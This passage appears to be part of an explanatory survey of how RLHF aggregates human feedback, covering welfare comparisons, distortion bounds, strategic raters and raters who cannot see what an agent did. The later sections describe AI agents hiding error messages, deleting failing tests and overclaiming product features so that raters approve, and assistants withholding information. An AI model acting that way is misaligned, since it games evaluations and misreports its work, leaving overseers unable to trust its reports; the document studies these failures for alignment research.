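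Take again the two users whose weights on moral caution and practical detail are (3, 1) and (−1, 2). One question offers a cautious reply, (1, 0), or a practical one, (0, 1). An equally common question offers two replies that are identical except that one has an extra point of detail, which both users prefer. Three systems that always give the more detailed reply to the second question compare as follows:

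| System | Chance of the cautious reply | User 1 | User 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average welfare | 0% | −0.25 | 1.25 | 0.50 |
| Highest average with nobody below zero | 25% | 0 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Reward model fitted to pooled choices | 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.38 |

The second row shows the method's practical advantage. A rule that nobody may do worse than under a coin toss is a linear constraint on the impact, so adding it makes the problem no harder to solve. The solution is the one that maximises a weighted average with extra weight on the people the rule protects.

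The third row follows from a result about ordinary RLHF. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that when the training questions match the ones the AI later faces, a linear reward model fitted to pooled comparisons has the same impact as a system that picks a random rater for each question and copies their choice. The result assumes that the model chooses between answers with the probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry formula, with no further optimisation. The table also assumes that the two users label equally often and never choose by mistake. Picking raters at random gives mild and strong preferences equal weight, so the average is lower. In the worst case, when a few people care intensely and most others mildly prefer the opposite, the loss of welfare has no limit.

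Wojtowicz and colleagues applied the method to 2,387 participants in the Community Alignment dataset, after reducing the replies to 15 features. Both the system with the highest average welfare and the one fitted to pooled choices left some participants worse off than a coin toss would have. Setting a minimum level of welfare removed the worst harms but lowered the average, and the average fell further as the minimum rose. A small number of participants accounted for most of that drop.

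The guarantees depend on knowing everyone's feature weights on a common scale, which questions will come up, and how often. They also require the features to stay fixed. The results hold only approximately if training changes the embedding or the features leave out something people care about. Wojtowicz and colleagues don't claim that 15 features are enough.

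## How much of what people want can be read from their choices?

To maximise the town's welfare directly, developers would need every resident's utilities on a common scale. But they can observe only residents' choices, which depend both on what residents want and on how well they reason about getting it.

### Preferences and mistakes

Suppose a resident bets on football every Saturday and loses money over the year. She may enjoy the excitement and think it worth the cost. She may want the money and overestimate her chances, or she may want to stop and lack the self-control. An assistant could predict next Saturday's bet equally well whichever explanation is true, but how it should help her depends on the explanation.

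Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how general the problem is. They describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's skills, biases and mistakes. A learner sees only the result, p(R). For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The proof is one line, because one possible planner produces that behaviour whatever the reward function is. All of these pairs fit the resident who bets:

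| What she wants | How she plans |
|---|---|
| Excitement and savings | Weighs both, but overestimates her chance of winning |
| To do exactly what she does | Always takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Nothing at all | Bets on Saturdays whatever she wants |
| To do anything except what she does | Always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |

A learner can resolve some ambiguities about rewards by watching a person who plans perfectly in enough different environments, but this ambiguity can remain however much the learner sees. It could also lead the AI to perform badly. Whatever policy the AI follows, its shortfall is at least half the largest possible under some reward function that fits the person's behaviour.

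When several theories fit the data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function. No pair can be much simpler than the behaviour, because running the planner on the reward function reproduces the behaviour. The last three pairs in the table come close to this minimum, since each needs only a description of the behaviour and a short instruction. The first pair must also specify how much the resident overestimates her chances, and in which circumstances.

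We can't even tell whether she likes betting by choosing the simplest explanation of her behaviour. If we reverse her reward function and also make the planner pursue the opposite of whatever reward it is given, the model produces the same behaviour and the program is only slightly longer.

Part of this argument is informal. Program length depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that realistic pairs are more complex than absurd ones, because "realistic" has no formal definition. One objection is that people judge each other's aims and mistakes all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share *normative assumptions* about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable. They think an AI would need some too.

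Asking the resident what she wants doesn't avoid the problem, because her answer is also behaviour. But the mild assumption that people usually mean what they say would rule out the reversed pair. The result therefore limits what a learner can infer from behaviour alone, without making preferences unknowable.

The Bradley–Terry model also makes this kind of assumption, treating mistakes as random and as rarer when the options differ more. If the resident overestimates her chances every week, her mistakes aren't random, and the model will count 52 losing bets as strong evidence that she likes betting.

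### What uncertain choices reveal

A more promising assumption is that people do their best with the information they use. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, apply it to decisions such as whether an emergency doctor should treat a patient for a heart attack. Let q be the probability that the patient is having one, c the loss from treating someone who isn't, and 1 − c the loss from failing to treat someone who is. Treating has an expected loss of (1 − q) × c and not treating has an expected loss of q × (1 − c), so the doctor should treat when q is at least c.

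A doctor who treats patients with a 20% chance of a heart attack, but not those with a 10% chance, must have a c between 0.1 and 0.2. To that doctor, a missed heart attack is between four and nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. The doctor's decisions reveal c only because the diagnosis is uncertain. If tests were perfect, every doctor would treat the same patients, whatever their c. By Laidlaw and Russell's formula, 74 decisions are enough to estimate c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence if patients' probabilities are evenly spread.

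A doctor who looks only at blood pressure and heart rate will make worse decisions, but the learner can still recover c if the doctor makes the best use of those two measurements. Under further conditions, this works even when the learner doesn't know which information the doctor ignores, though the learner then needs to observe more decisions.

But Laidlaw and Russell also show that if the learner assumes only that the doctor's decisions are *close* to the best possible, it can't identify c even with unlimited data. Their method therefore depends on a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe. That assumption seems reasonable for experienced doctors, but less so for the resident who bets, because her mistake may be misjudging the odds.

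The learner may not need to know someone's preferences exactly. Lazzati and Metelli treat each piece of feedback as a constraint that rules out some reward functions, and they judge the remaining set by how well it supports the decision at hand. Suppose a resident's choices show that her weight on nightlife is between 0.3 and 0.7. That range is enough to choose between two plans if the first is better for anyone with a weight above 0.2. Now suppose the gain from choosing plan R over plan S is her weight minus 0.4. Choosing R could leave her at most 0.1 worse off than choosing S, while choosing S could leave her up to 0.3 worse off than choosing R, so R is safer. Most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward function that fits the data, so they could pick a weight of 0.3 and choose S.

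All these methods assume that the person has a preference to find. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that raters often don't have one, especially on questions about values. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that when people were asked the same political question months apart, many answered essentially at random. People also construct preferences on the spot, and may choose differently when a "90% survival rate" is described as a "10% mortality rate".

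Ghafouri and colleagues analyzed two datasets and found that removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's judgment about harm on 18.6% of prompts. The new majorities aren't necessarily right, because inconsistent raters may also hold different views from everyone else. Even consistent raters may be answering different questions, such as when one always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive.

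### Comparing one person's utility with another's

Even if developers learned how each resident ranks every plan and every gamble between plans, those rankings would determine each resident's utility function only up to its zero point and unit, assuming they obey the axioms of expected utility. If u represents a resident's preferences, so does a × u + b for any positive a and any b, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit both represent temperature. Developers could not learn from any choices between plans or gambles which value of a makes one resident's unit equal to another's.

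Harsanyi's theorem doesn't supply the missing unit. It makes society's utility, W, a weighted sum of the residents' utilities, plus a constant:

W = a_1·u_1 + a_2·u_2 + … + a_N·u_N + b

Society is indifferent between two gambles whenever every resident is, so its utility, W, can depend only on the residents' utilities. For society and for each resident, the utility of a gamble is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes, and only a linear formula for W preserves this. If society also prefers one gamble to another whenever some residents do and none prefer the other, the formula can give every resident's utility a positive weight.

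But doubling u_1 and halving a_1 leaves W unchanged, so "equal weights" has no meaning until someone chooses the units. The economist Amartya Sen also questioned whether numbers that represent a person's choices between gambles measure how well off that person is.

Sen also worked out which comparisons different welfare judgments need. For example, the three users who judged replies A, B and C at the start had utilities of (10, 2, 2) for A, (1, 10, 10) for B and (5, 5, 5) for C.

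- Tripling User 1's numbers changes none of that user's choices, but it gives A the highest total, with 34 against 23 for B and 25 for C. A sum therefore requires comparing the size of one person's gains with another's.
- Adding 5 to all of User 1's numbers leaves B with the highest total. But it changes the egalitarian choice from C to B, because the worst-off person now has 6 under B and 5 under C. Egalitarian welfare requires comparing how well off people are, which a sum doesn't.

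Sen pointed out that rough comparisons are often enough. Nobody needs an exact scale to judge that the Romans lost more than Nero gained when Rome burned. In the chatbot example, B has the highest total unless one of User 1's units is worth about 1.8 or more of the others'. Someone confident that it is worth less can choose B without knowing the exact figure.

When no such judgment is available, researchers often normalise the utilities. *Unit range* sets each person's worst option to 0 and best to 1. *Unit sum* makes each person's utilities add up to 1, usually with none below zero. Suppose five residents choose between a tram, a park and a pool. Two care only about the tram, and three like the park and the pool almost equally:

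| | Residents 1–2 | Residents 3–5 | Average, unit range | Average, unit sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tram | 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Park | 0 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| Pool | 0 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.28 |

The park wins with unit range. With unit sum, the last three residents must split their total between two options, about 0.53 to the park and 0.47 to the pool, so the tram wins.

Unit range also depends on which options are listed. Suppose the town adds an incinerator. The last three residents prefer the tram to the incinerator by as much as they prefer the park to the tram, and the first two rate the incinerator and the park equally. The last three residents' utility for the tram then rises from 0 to 0.5, which raises the tram's average to 0.70. The park's average stays at 0.60, so adding an option that nobody wants changes the winner. Both normalisations may be defensible as rules of fairness,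 but they don't measure how much people care.

### What pooled votes hide

Even if the town agrees on a scale from 0 to 1, pooled comparisons can fail to show which reply gives higher average welfare. If 60% of people prefer reply y to reply y′ by 0.1, and the other 40% prefer y′ by 0.9, average welfare is higher under y′ by 0.4 × 0.9 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.30. If every gap is 0.5, average welfare is higher under y by 0.10. If everyone votes for the reply they prefer, y wins 60% to 40% in both cases.

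Real raters are less consistent when two replies seem about equally good, so their votes contain some information about how strongly they prefer one reply to the other. But Halpern and colleagues explain that vote shares can't reliably identify the better reply unless the probability of choosing it rises linearly with the utility gap. In the Bradley–Terry model, that probability follows a curve that flattens as the gap grows, so a gap ten times as large has less than ten times the effect on the vote.

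*Distortion* measures how much welfare this can cost. It is the worst-case ratio between the best achievable welfare and the welfare a rule delivers from limited data, so a distortion of 2 means the rule might deliver only half of what was possible. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate it for RLHF and its rivals. They let each rater have their own utilities between 0 and 1, without requiring unit range or unit sum, and assume that

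P(rater prefers y to y′) = σ(η × (u(y) − u(y′)))

where σ is the logistic function. The parameter η determines how reliably raters choose the reply they like better. When η is low, they often pick the other one unless the gap is large. When η is high, they nearly always pick the one they like better, even if the gap is small, and their votes reveal little about how much they care.

| η | Chance of picking the better reply, gap of 0.1 | Same, gap of 1 | Lowest distortion any rule can guarantee | Upper limit on distortion for RLHF |
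|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 62% | 99% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 73% | over 99.9% | 5.00 | 25 |
| 20 | 88% | over 99.9% | 10.0 | 100 |

The fourth column is (η/2) × (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η)), which is close to η/2 when η is large. It applies when each rater makes one comparison and there are many possible replies. Even an unlimited number of raters can't improve on it. The last column is the square of the fourth and applies to RLHF without a KL penalty, which chooses the Borda winner. Gölz and colleagues also show that RLHF's distortion is at least about η when η is large, roughly twice the best possible distortion.

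An example with η = 5 shows why no rule can do better. Suppose 10% of people have a utility of 1 for one special reply and 0 for the others. The remaining 90% have a utility of 0 for the special reply and 0.044 for each of the others. The small group nearly always votes for the special reply, and the large group votes against it slightly more often than not, so the special reply wins exactly half its comparisons. Every other pair of replies also splits evenly. The special reply has an average utility of 0.10 and each of the others has 0.04, but the votes don't distinguish it from them. With many replies, any rule will probably fail to choose it.

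Nash learning from human feedback achieves this best possible guarantee. The policy it finds is preferred at least half the time to any rival the developers allow, including the rival with the highest welfare. To turn this into a statement about welfare, Gölz and colleagues replace the curve with a straight-line limit. For any utilities u and v between 0 and 1,

σ(η(u − v)) − 1/2 ≤ η × (u/4 − ℓ × v), where ℓ = (σ(η) − 1/2)/η

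Let u be a person's utility for the Nash policy's reply and v their utility for the rival's reply. Averaged over people and replies, the left side is at least zero, so a quarter of the Nash policy's welfare must be at least ℓ times the rival's. With η = 5, ℓ is about 0.099, so the rival's welfare is at most 0.25/0.099, or about 2.53, times the Nash policy's. This bound holds for any choice of comparison pairs and any limit on how far the policy may move from the starting model, as long as the rival obeys the same limit.

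RLHF has no such protection. With a KL limit, its distortion can grow exponentially with η, and it can be unlimited if the two replies in each comparison are not drawn independently. Here is a case with η = 10, adapted from Gölz and colleagues' proof:

| | Reply a | Reply b | Reply c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for 999 people in 1,000 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility for 1 person in 1,000 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
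| Share of votes against c | 0.06% | 0.10% | – |

If c appears in the training data 2,000 times as often as a or b, the reward model learns about a and b almost entirely from their comparisons with c. Reply b does slightly better against c because of its one enthusiastic supporter, so it gets a higher reward than a. If the starting model almost never produces c, and the KL limit keeps it that way, the policy has to choose between a and b. It chooses b, although a has about 100 times the average utility of b.

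This example depends on a large mismatch between the replies in the training data and those the model tends to produce. Developers often collect comparisons of the starting model's own outputs, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when both sets of replies have the same distribution. All these figures are worst cases, so ordinary losses may be much smaller.

The model also depends on the strong assumption that η is the same for everyone. If two raters care equally, but one votes carefully and the other carelessly, the model will treat the careless rater's preferences as weaker. In effect, it compares people's utilities by how consistently they choose, and there is no way to tell from their choices whether that comparison is right.

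Distortion can be low on average but high for some group. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the optimal guarantee to every group on a list fixed in advance, even if the groups overlap. Its policy gives users different replies depending on their groups. If nearly all members of a group have the same favourite reply, and the policy is free to give it to them, that group's distortion approaches 1.

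Brodkey and colleagues tested this on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person. The distortion for the worst-off group averaged 1.08, against 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. Both are mild, but because the researchers simulated the comparisons, the test doesn't show how well the model of raters fits real raters. It also assumes that one person's rating means the same as another's.

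More answers from each rater could help, because several answers from one person can reveal more than a single vote. But Gölz and colleagues prove that the same lower bound still applies to RLHF and Nash learning, which ignore who gave which answer.

### Would raters answer honestly?

If welfare depends on how strongly people feel, developers could ask them, but raters who know how their answers will be used may gain by exaggerating. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, give the example of online reviewers who leave extreme ratings to pull the average toward their own view.

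Asking people for rankings doesn't remove the incentive to misreport. In the earlier example, 55% of people ranked three replies A, B, C and 45% ranked them B, C, A, which gave B the highest Borda score and therefore the highest reward. If A's supporters all claim to prefer C to B, the scores become 0.55 for A, 0.45 for B and 0.50 for C, and A wins. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that raters can have this kind of reason to misreport because RLHF resembles the Borda count.

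The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that the problem extends far beyond the Borda count. Their result covers any rule that picks one winner from people's rankings without using chance, accepts every possible ranking, and lets at least three options win. Under any such rule, either the same person's favourite always wins, or someone can sometimes get a better result by misreporting their ranking. A rule is *strategyproof* if misreporting never gets anyone a better result.

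Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply the theorem to AI training. They show that a single strategic rater can make the policy from one existing method almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating a preference about a feature nobody cares about. For example, a rater whose favourite reply is the only one that rhymes could claim to care enormously about rhyme. But strategyproof methods, which give raters no incentive to lie, can also do badly. With k raters, any such method delivers at most 1/k of the best possible welfare in the worst case, which is 1% with 100 raters.

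One compromise is to estimate each rater's feature weights separately and take the median for each feature. A rater whose weight is already above the median can't raise the median by claiming an even higher weight. The method also makes a cautious allowance for errors in the estimates. If the AI can adjust each feature independently and the data cover enough cases, the gain from lying shrinks as raters make more comparisons.

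Part of the welfare loss in Kleine Buening and colleagues' guarantee grows with the square root of the number of features divided by the number of raters, so an embedding with thousands of numbers may require many thousands of raters. Taking the median can also erase a strong minority interest. If two residents in 100 need step-free access and the rest have no preference, the median weight on access is zero.

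Another solution is to pick a rater at random and follow that person's preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that this is strategyproof, because an honest report gets the chosen rater what they want and the other raters' reports have no effect. In their model, holding a separate majority vote on each question the AI will face is also strategyproof. Both methods resist exaggeration by ignoring how strongly people feel, but maximising welfare requires that information.

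Payments could give raters a reason to be honest without discarding that information. Park and colleagues ask raters to assign a probability to each possible answer, and impose costs designed to make honesty each rater's best choice. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) looks for a rule under which honest workers gain more influence or pay over time. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes older schemes that can reward honest opinions when nobody knows the right answer.

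Such schemes are easier to run with contracted raters than with the public. *Users as Annotators* (2025) notes that contracts, performance tests and questions with known answers are not feasible when the raters are anonymous users.

These results concern incentives and don't show how often raters lie. A rater who is paid by the hour and will never learn how the model turned out has little reason to lie, and carelessness is probably the bigger problem. Residents who know their answers will decide a tram route have much more reason to exaggerate.

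## What happens when the people giving feedback cannot see what the AI did?

The rater approved the work of the coding agent that deleted its failing tests because the rater read only the agent's report. Raters don't see much of what agents do, such as web searches and tool calls, and the logs are too long to read, so they often have to guess what happened. Training then favours any behaviour that leads raters to guess that the work went well.

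### Raters judge what they believe happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, turn this into a model. Let s be the full history of what happened during a task, and G(s) its true value to the rater. The rater sees only an observation o, such as a log, and has a belief B(s | o), which gives the probability of each history given that log. The rater judges the log by its expected value:

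judged value of o = sum over s of B(s | o) × G(s)

Raters choose between two logs according to the Bradley–Terry model, with these judged values as the scores. Suppose each history always produces the same observation, and the developer wrongly assumes that raters see everything. With unlimited comparisons, the reward model then matches the judged values up to a constant. Training therefore optimizes the policy for the highest average judged value, regardless of the policy's true value.

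Suppose an agent installs software. A success is worth 1 and leaves a clean log. A failure is worth −1 and leaves an error message, unless the agent suppresses it. Raters who see a clean log believe the agent succeeded with probability 0.8 and hid a failure with probability 0.2, so they rate it 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. They correctly rate a visible failure −1, but they rate a hidden failure 0.6 even though it is also worth −1.

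Now suppose a careful installation works 90% of the time and a quick one 50%:

| Policy | True value | Judged value | Overestimation | Underestimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, errors shown | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Careful, errors hidden | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Quick, errors hidden | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The *overestimation error* of a history is the amount by which its judged value exceeds its true value, or zero if it doesn't. The *underestimation error* is the reverse, and the table gives the average of each. Training selects either of the policies that hide errors over the one that shows them. Once errors are hidden, training also rewards careful work no more than quick work, because no log shows an error.

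Lang and colleagues define two kinds of failure, each relative to some reference policy:

- *Deceptive inflation* raises both the average overestimation error and the average judged value. It requires no intent to deceive.
- *Overjustification* lowers the average underestimation error but also lowers the true value. Their example is a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how hard they worked, which leaves no time to plan what to do next.

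Quick work that hides errors is deceptive inflation when compared with careful work that leaves errors visible. It also meets the definition of overjustification, but only because fewer installations succeed, so the people giving feedback underrate fewer successes. The definition of overjustification is therefore broader than the name suggests.

Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these failures must occur under certain conditions. Take a policy that is best by judged value but not by true value, and compare it with one that is best by true value but not by judged value. If each history always produces the same observation, the first policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof starts from the fact that, for any policy,

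average judged value − average true value = average overestimation − average underestimation

Moving from the truly best policy to the one that looks best raises the judged value and lowers the true value, so judged value minus true value goes up. That difference equals overestimation minus underestimation, so overestimation must rise or underestimation must fall.

The model assumes that raters don't know which policy produced the log. A perfect reasoner who knew that the agent did quick installations and hid its errors would realise that half the clean logs were failures and rate each clean log 0, which is correct on average. Ordinary suspicion helps less, because raters in the example prefer a clean log to a visible failure unless they are certain that it hides one. If they rated a hidden failure −3 instead of −1, making it worse than a visible one, they would still prefer the clean log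 unless they thought at least half of all clean logs hid failures.

Lang and colleagues also ran small simulations in which an agent had to install two software packages. The rater saw a log and, if it didn't mention the second package, had to guess why. The researchers compared standard RLHF with a version that took the rater's exact beliefs into account:

| Second package | Rater's belief if the log doesn't mention it | Standard RLHF | RLHF that models the belief |
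|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 50% hidden failure, 50% not attempted | Installs, hides errors | Installs, hides errors |
| CUDA | 90% hidden failure, 10% not attempted | Installs, shows errors | Skips it (best) |
| NumPy | 90% success, 10% not attempted | Skips it | Installs, normal log (best) |
| NumPy | 10% success, 90% not attempted | Installs, very long log | Installs, normal log (best) |

Standard RLHF never found the best policy. In the second row, installation had only a 10% chance of working, so the agent should have skipped it, but the suspicious rater would have mistaken the silence for a hidden failure. Modelling the rater's beliefs led to the best policy in three of the four cases, though the researchers attributed one of these to luck. These are toy problems with simulated raters whose beliefs the learner knew exactly, so they illustrate the theory but don't show how often the failures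 occur in practice.

### What stays ambiguous when the beliefs are known

Knowing the rater's beliefs isn't always enough, because the feedback may not contain the missing information. In the installation example, let x be the value of a success and y the value of a hidden failure, with a visible failure fixed at −1. Feedback on clean logs establishes only that

0.8x + 0.2y = 0.6

The true values, x = 1 and y = −1, satisfy this equation. But so do x = 0.5 and y = 1, which score a hidden failure higher than a success.

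Lang and colleagues prove that, in general, two value functions lead to the same feedback exactly when their difference averages to the same constant under the rater's belief about what happened, for every possible observation. If the value of a history is a sum of rewards for individual states, developers can also rule out any function that can't be written as such a sum. This removes all the ambiguity in the NumPy task but not in the CUDA task. In another example, some value functions that fit the feedback lead to even worse policies than standard RLHF would.

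More varied observations can help. Suppose some logs also include a test run, and raters believe that a clean log with a test run means success with probability 0.95. If they rate such a log 0.9, this gives a second equation, 0.95x + 0.05y = 0.9. Only x = 1 and y = −1 satisfy both equations.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, develop this idea. They doubt that people form probabilities over entire histories, and assume instead that a rater believes certain features to be present to certain degrees. The value of a history is the sum of its features, each multiplied by how much the rater likes it. In one example, a child called Alice rates four stories:

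| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear plot | Scariness | Moral lessons | Alice's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Subtracting twice the second row from the fourth shows that one unit of non-linear plot has a value of 2. The second row then gives a value of −1 for moral lessons, and the other rows give −2 for rule-breaking and 1 for scariness. Four ratings are enough because the stories combine the features in four independent ways. In general, the feedback determines the value of every possible history if we can get each history's true features by adding and subtracting multiples of the rater's beliefs about the observations.

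This condition can hold even when raters make some mistakes. In another of Lang and Forré's examples, a rater judges four blocks of code and misses a security flaw in one of them. Since the rater never believes a flaw is present, the feedback fits a reward function that rewards flaws as well as one that penalizes them. Adding a block in which the rater notices a flaw shows which function is right, even if the rater still misses the other flaw. But this works only if the developers know what the rater noticed in each block.

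Nobody has a list of the features raters use, so Lang and Forré suggest using a capable language model's internal representations, which may encode the features people care about. If raters lack only information, developers could train the reward model on just what raters saw and then apply it to the full record. If raters also lack expertise, a model would have to imitate their misunderstandings. Suggestions for doing this include telling the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version of it. Lang and Forré call all these ideas preliminary and don't test them. Imitating misunderstandings looks especially doubtful, because a less capable model won't necessarily make the same mistakes as a person.

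### What if the model of beliefs is slightly wrong?

Lang and colleagues prove that if knowing the rater's beliefs exactly would remove all ambiguity, then a small enough mistake about those beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred values.

Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, study a related problem in which the learner's own beliefs are wrong. The learner can't see the true state of the world, so it infers the state from a record of actions and observations, using an imperfect model of how the world works. Mistakes at one step can carry over to the next. The researchers prove that after t steps,

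average belief error ≤ (error added per step) × (1 − α^t) / (1 − α), where α = (1 − κ_P) × (4 − 3κ_Φ)

Here κ_P is the smallest overlap between the probabilities of what happens next from any two states, and κ_Φ is the smallest overlap between the probabilities of what the learner observes in any two states. The result requires α to be below 1. If κ_P = 0.7 and κ_Φ = 0.5, α is 0.75, so the total error never exceeds four times the error added at each step, however long the record is. If the next state depends almost entirely on the current one, the condition can fail, and then the theorem gives no guarantee.

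Zolnouri and Cayci then bound the error in the learned reward. One part of the bound shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. Another part depends on the belief error and doesn't shrink with more comparisons. When the belief error is small, this part is roughly proportional to its square root, so developers would have to cut the belief error to about a quarter to halve it. Since this is only an upper bound, it doesn't prove that extra comparisons stop helping. The result also assumes that raters' choices follow the correct beliefs given the record, so it doesn't cover raters who are themselves misled.

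### Waiting until the consequences are visible

Developers can ask for feedback later, when raters know more, instead of modelling raters' beliefs. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RLHS* with chatbots that advise shoppers. The chatbot could see the features of three products, but the shopper had to ask about them. In standard training, a simulated shopper rated the conversation as soon as it ended. In *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation*, the shopper rated it only after deciding whether to buy and after a language model had simulated the outcome, such as whether the television really had the 8K resolution the shopper needed.

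The researchers scored each decision by its *true utility*. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that didn't meet the requirement scored −1. Buying a product that met it scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. During standard training, satisfaction rose while true utility fell below zero. One model learned to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when they didn't.

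Liang and colleagues then ran a study with 200 people, half of whom used each kind of chatbot:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots got nearly the same immediate ratings, although one left people much worse off. Hindsight helps because exaggerating a television's features doesn't change what the simulation shows about it. Liang and colleagues argue that hindsight helps even if the simulation is sometimes wrong, as long as its errors don't depend on what the chatbot told the shopper.

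A television's resolution is easy to check, but the consequences of a town plan could take decades to appear, and a simulation might miss the most important ones. Hindsight also doesn't help when a failure stays hidden. If the simulated outcome of deleting the failing tests is another clean report, the rater will approve the AI's work again.

### Would an assistant that shared our goals show us everything?

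Unlike RLHF, an *assistance game* treats the person and the AI as partners. Both get the same reward, but only the person knows what it depends on, so the AI has to learn this from what the person does. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each partner, that together earn the highest expected reward. Asking questions and teaching can emerge as part of a solution without anyone programming them in. Assistance games are a mathematical version of Russell's three principles.

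Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, study cases where neither the person nor the assistant sees everything. In one example, an assistant has a 50% chance of successfully installing software on a machine that keeps no logs. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it didn't. Without a log, running the experiment has an expected value of −0.5, so the person does nothing and gets 0. If the assistant turns logging on, the person runs the experiment only after a success, and the expected value is 0.5. An assistant that shares the person's goals therefore reveals its errors, whereas RLHF can teach an assistant to hide them.

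The researchers prove that if the assistant sees nothing the person can't, some best pair of policies never involves withholding information. But they also find three reasons why even a perfectly aligned assistant might withhold some:

- **To pass on what only it knows.** A person is choosing from a list of software versions, and only the assistant can see which ones are compatible with the rest of the system. If it can't send messages, the best it can do is remove the incompatible versions from the list. The list is shorter, but someone who knows the assistant's policy learns more from it.
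- **To find out what the person wants.** A person is choosing between two computers of the same type. The assistant makes one look like a different type, because the choice will then reveal which type the person prefers. It can use this knowledge in later decisions.
- **To prevent mistakes.** A person has to choose between two settings. The worse one is worth 0 and the better one is worth 1 or 7, with equal probability. A long manual gives the exact value, while a summary says only which is better, so its expected value is 4.

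The third case depends on how people make mistakes. Suppose they follow the Bradley–Terry model, with these values as the scores. With the summary, they choose correctly 98.2% of the time and get 3.93 on average. With the manual, they choose correctly 73.1% of the time when the gap is 1 and 99.9% of the time when it is 7, and get 3.86 on average. The summary does better only because, under this model, people make more mistakes when less is at stake.

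The first two reasons disappear if both sides can exchange messages freely. At least one optimal pair of policies then involves no withholding, and the person can take everything at face value. But Emmons and colleagues point out that real messages take time and effort, and people may not understand them.

They also simulated a choice between five products, each worth the sum of two attributes. The person could see one attribute of every product, and the assistant could see the other attribute of some of them. The assistant could only communicate by hiding products. When it had no information of its own, every product it hid made the result worse. The more it knew, the more products it was best to hide, but only up to a point, because the person could not use what they knew about a hidden product. If the person chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding all but one product.

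All of this assumes that the assistant shares the person's goals. Users can't easily tell whether an assistant shortened a list to help them or to look good. Emmons and colleagues suggest that assistants could disclose when they withhold something and let users override that choice.

### When people vote on different beliefs

The methods above are designed for one person, or for raters who all want the same thing. With several people, differences in belief can look like differences in preference. Suppose ten raters all value a successful installation at 1, a hidden failure at −1, and an honest message that the agent didn't attempt the installation at 0. They compare that message with a clean log. Six think a clean log means success with probability 0.8, so they give it an expected value of 0.6 and vote for it. The other four, who are experienced programmers, put the probability at 0.3, so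 they give it an expected value of −0.4 and vote for the message.

The clean log wins by six votes to four, and its average judged value is also positive, at 0.2. But if only 5% of this agent's clean logs are real successes, a clean log is worth −0.9 on average, and all ten raters would reject it if they knew this. Giving each rater a separate reward model wouldn't solve the problem, because it would record six people as liking clean logs when they actually like working software.

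People can also agree for incompatible reasons. A rater who thinks a clean log means success with probability 0.6, and who doesn't mind hidden failures at all, also rates the log at 0.6. This rater votes exactly like the six trusting ones but wants something different. Lang and colleagues' method can separate a rater's beliefs from their values only if the beliefs are known, and they note that those beliefs can vary from person to person.

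The same problem affects the economic theory behind the proposal. Harsanyi's theorem concerns gambles whose odds everyone accepts, so when everyone prefers one gamble to another, society has good reason to prefer it too. If people disagree about the odds, that reasoning can fail. The economists Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler gave the example of two men who agree to fight a duel because each expects to win. Suppose each values winning at 1, losing at −5 and not fighting at 0, and each thinks he has an 85% chance of winning. Each expects a utility of 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.10 from fighting, so both prefer to fight. But one will win and the other will lose, so their total utility will be 1 − 5 = −4, whatever the true odds are.

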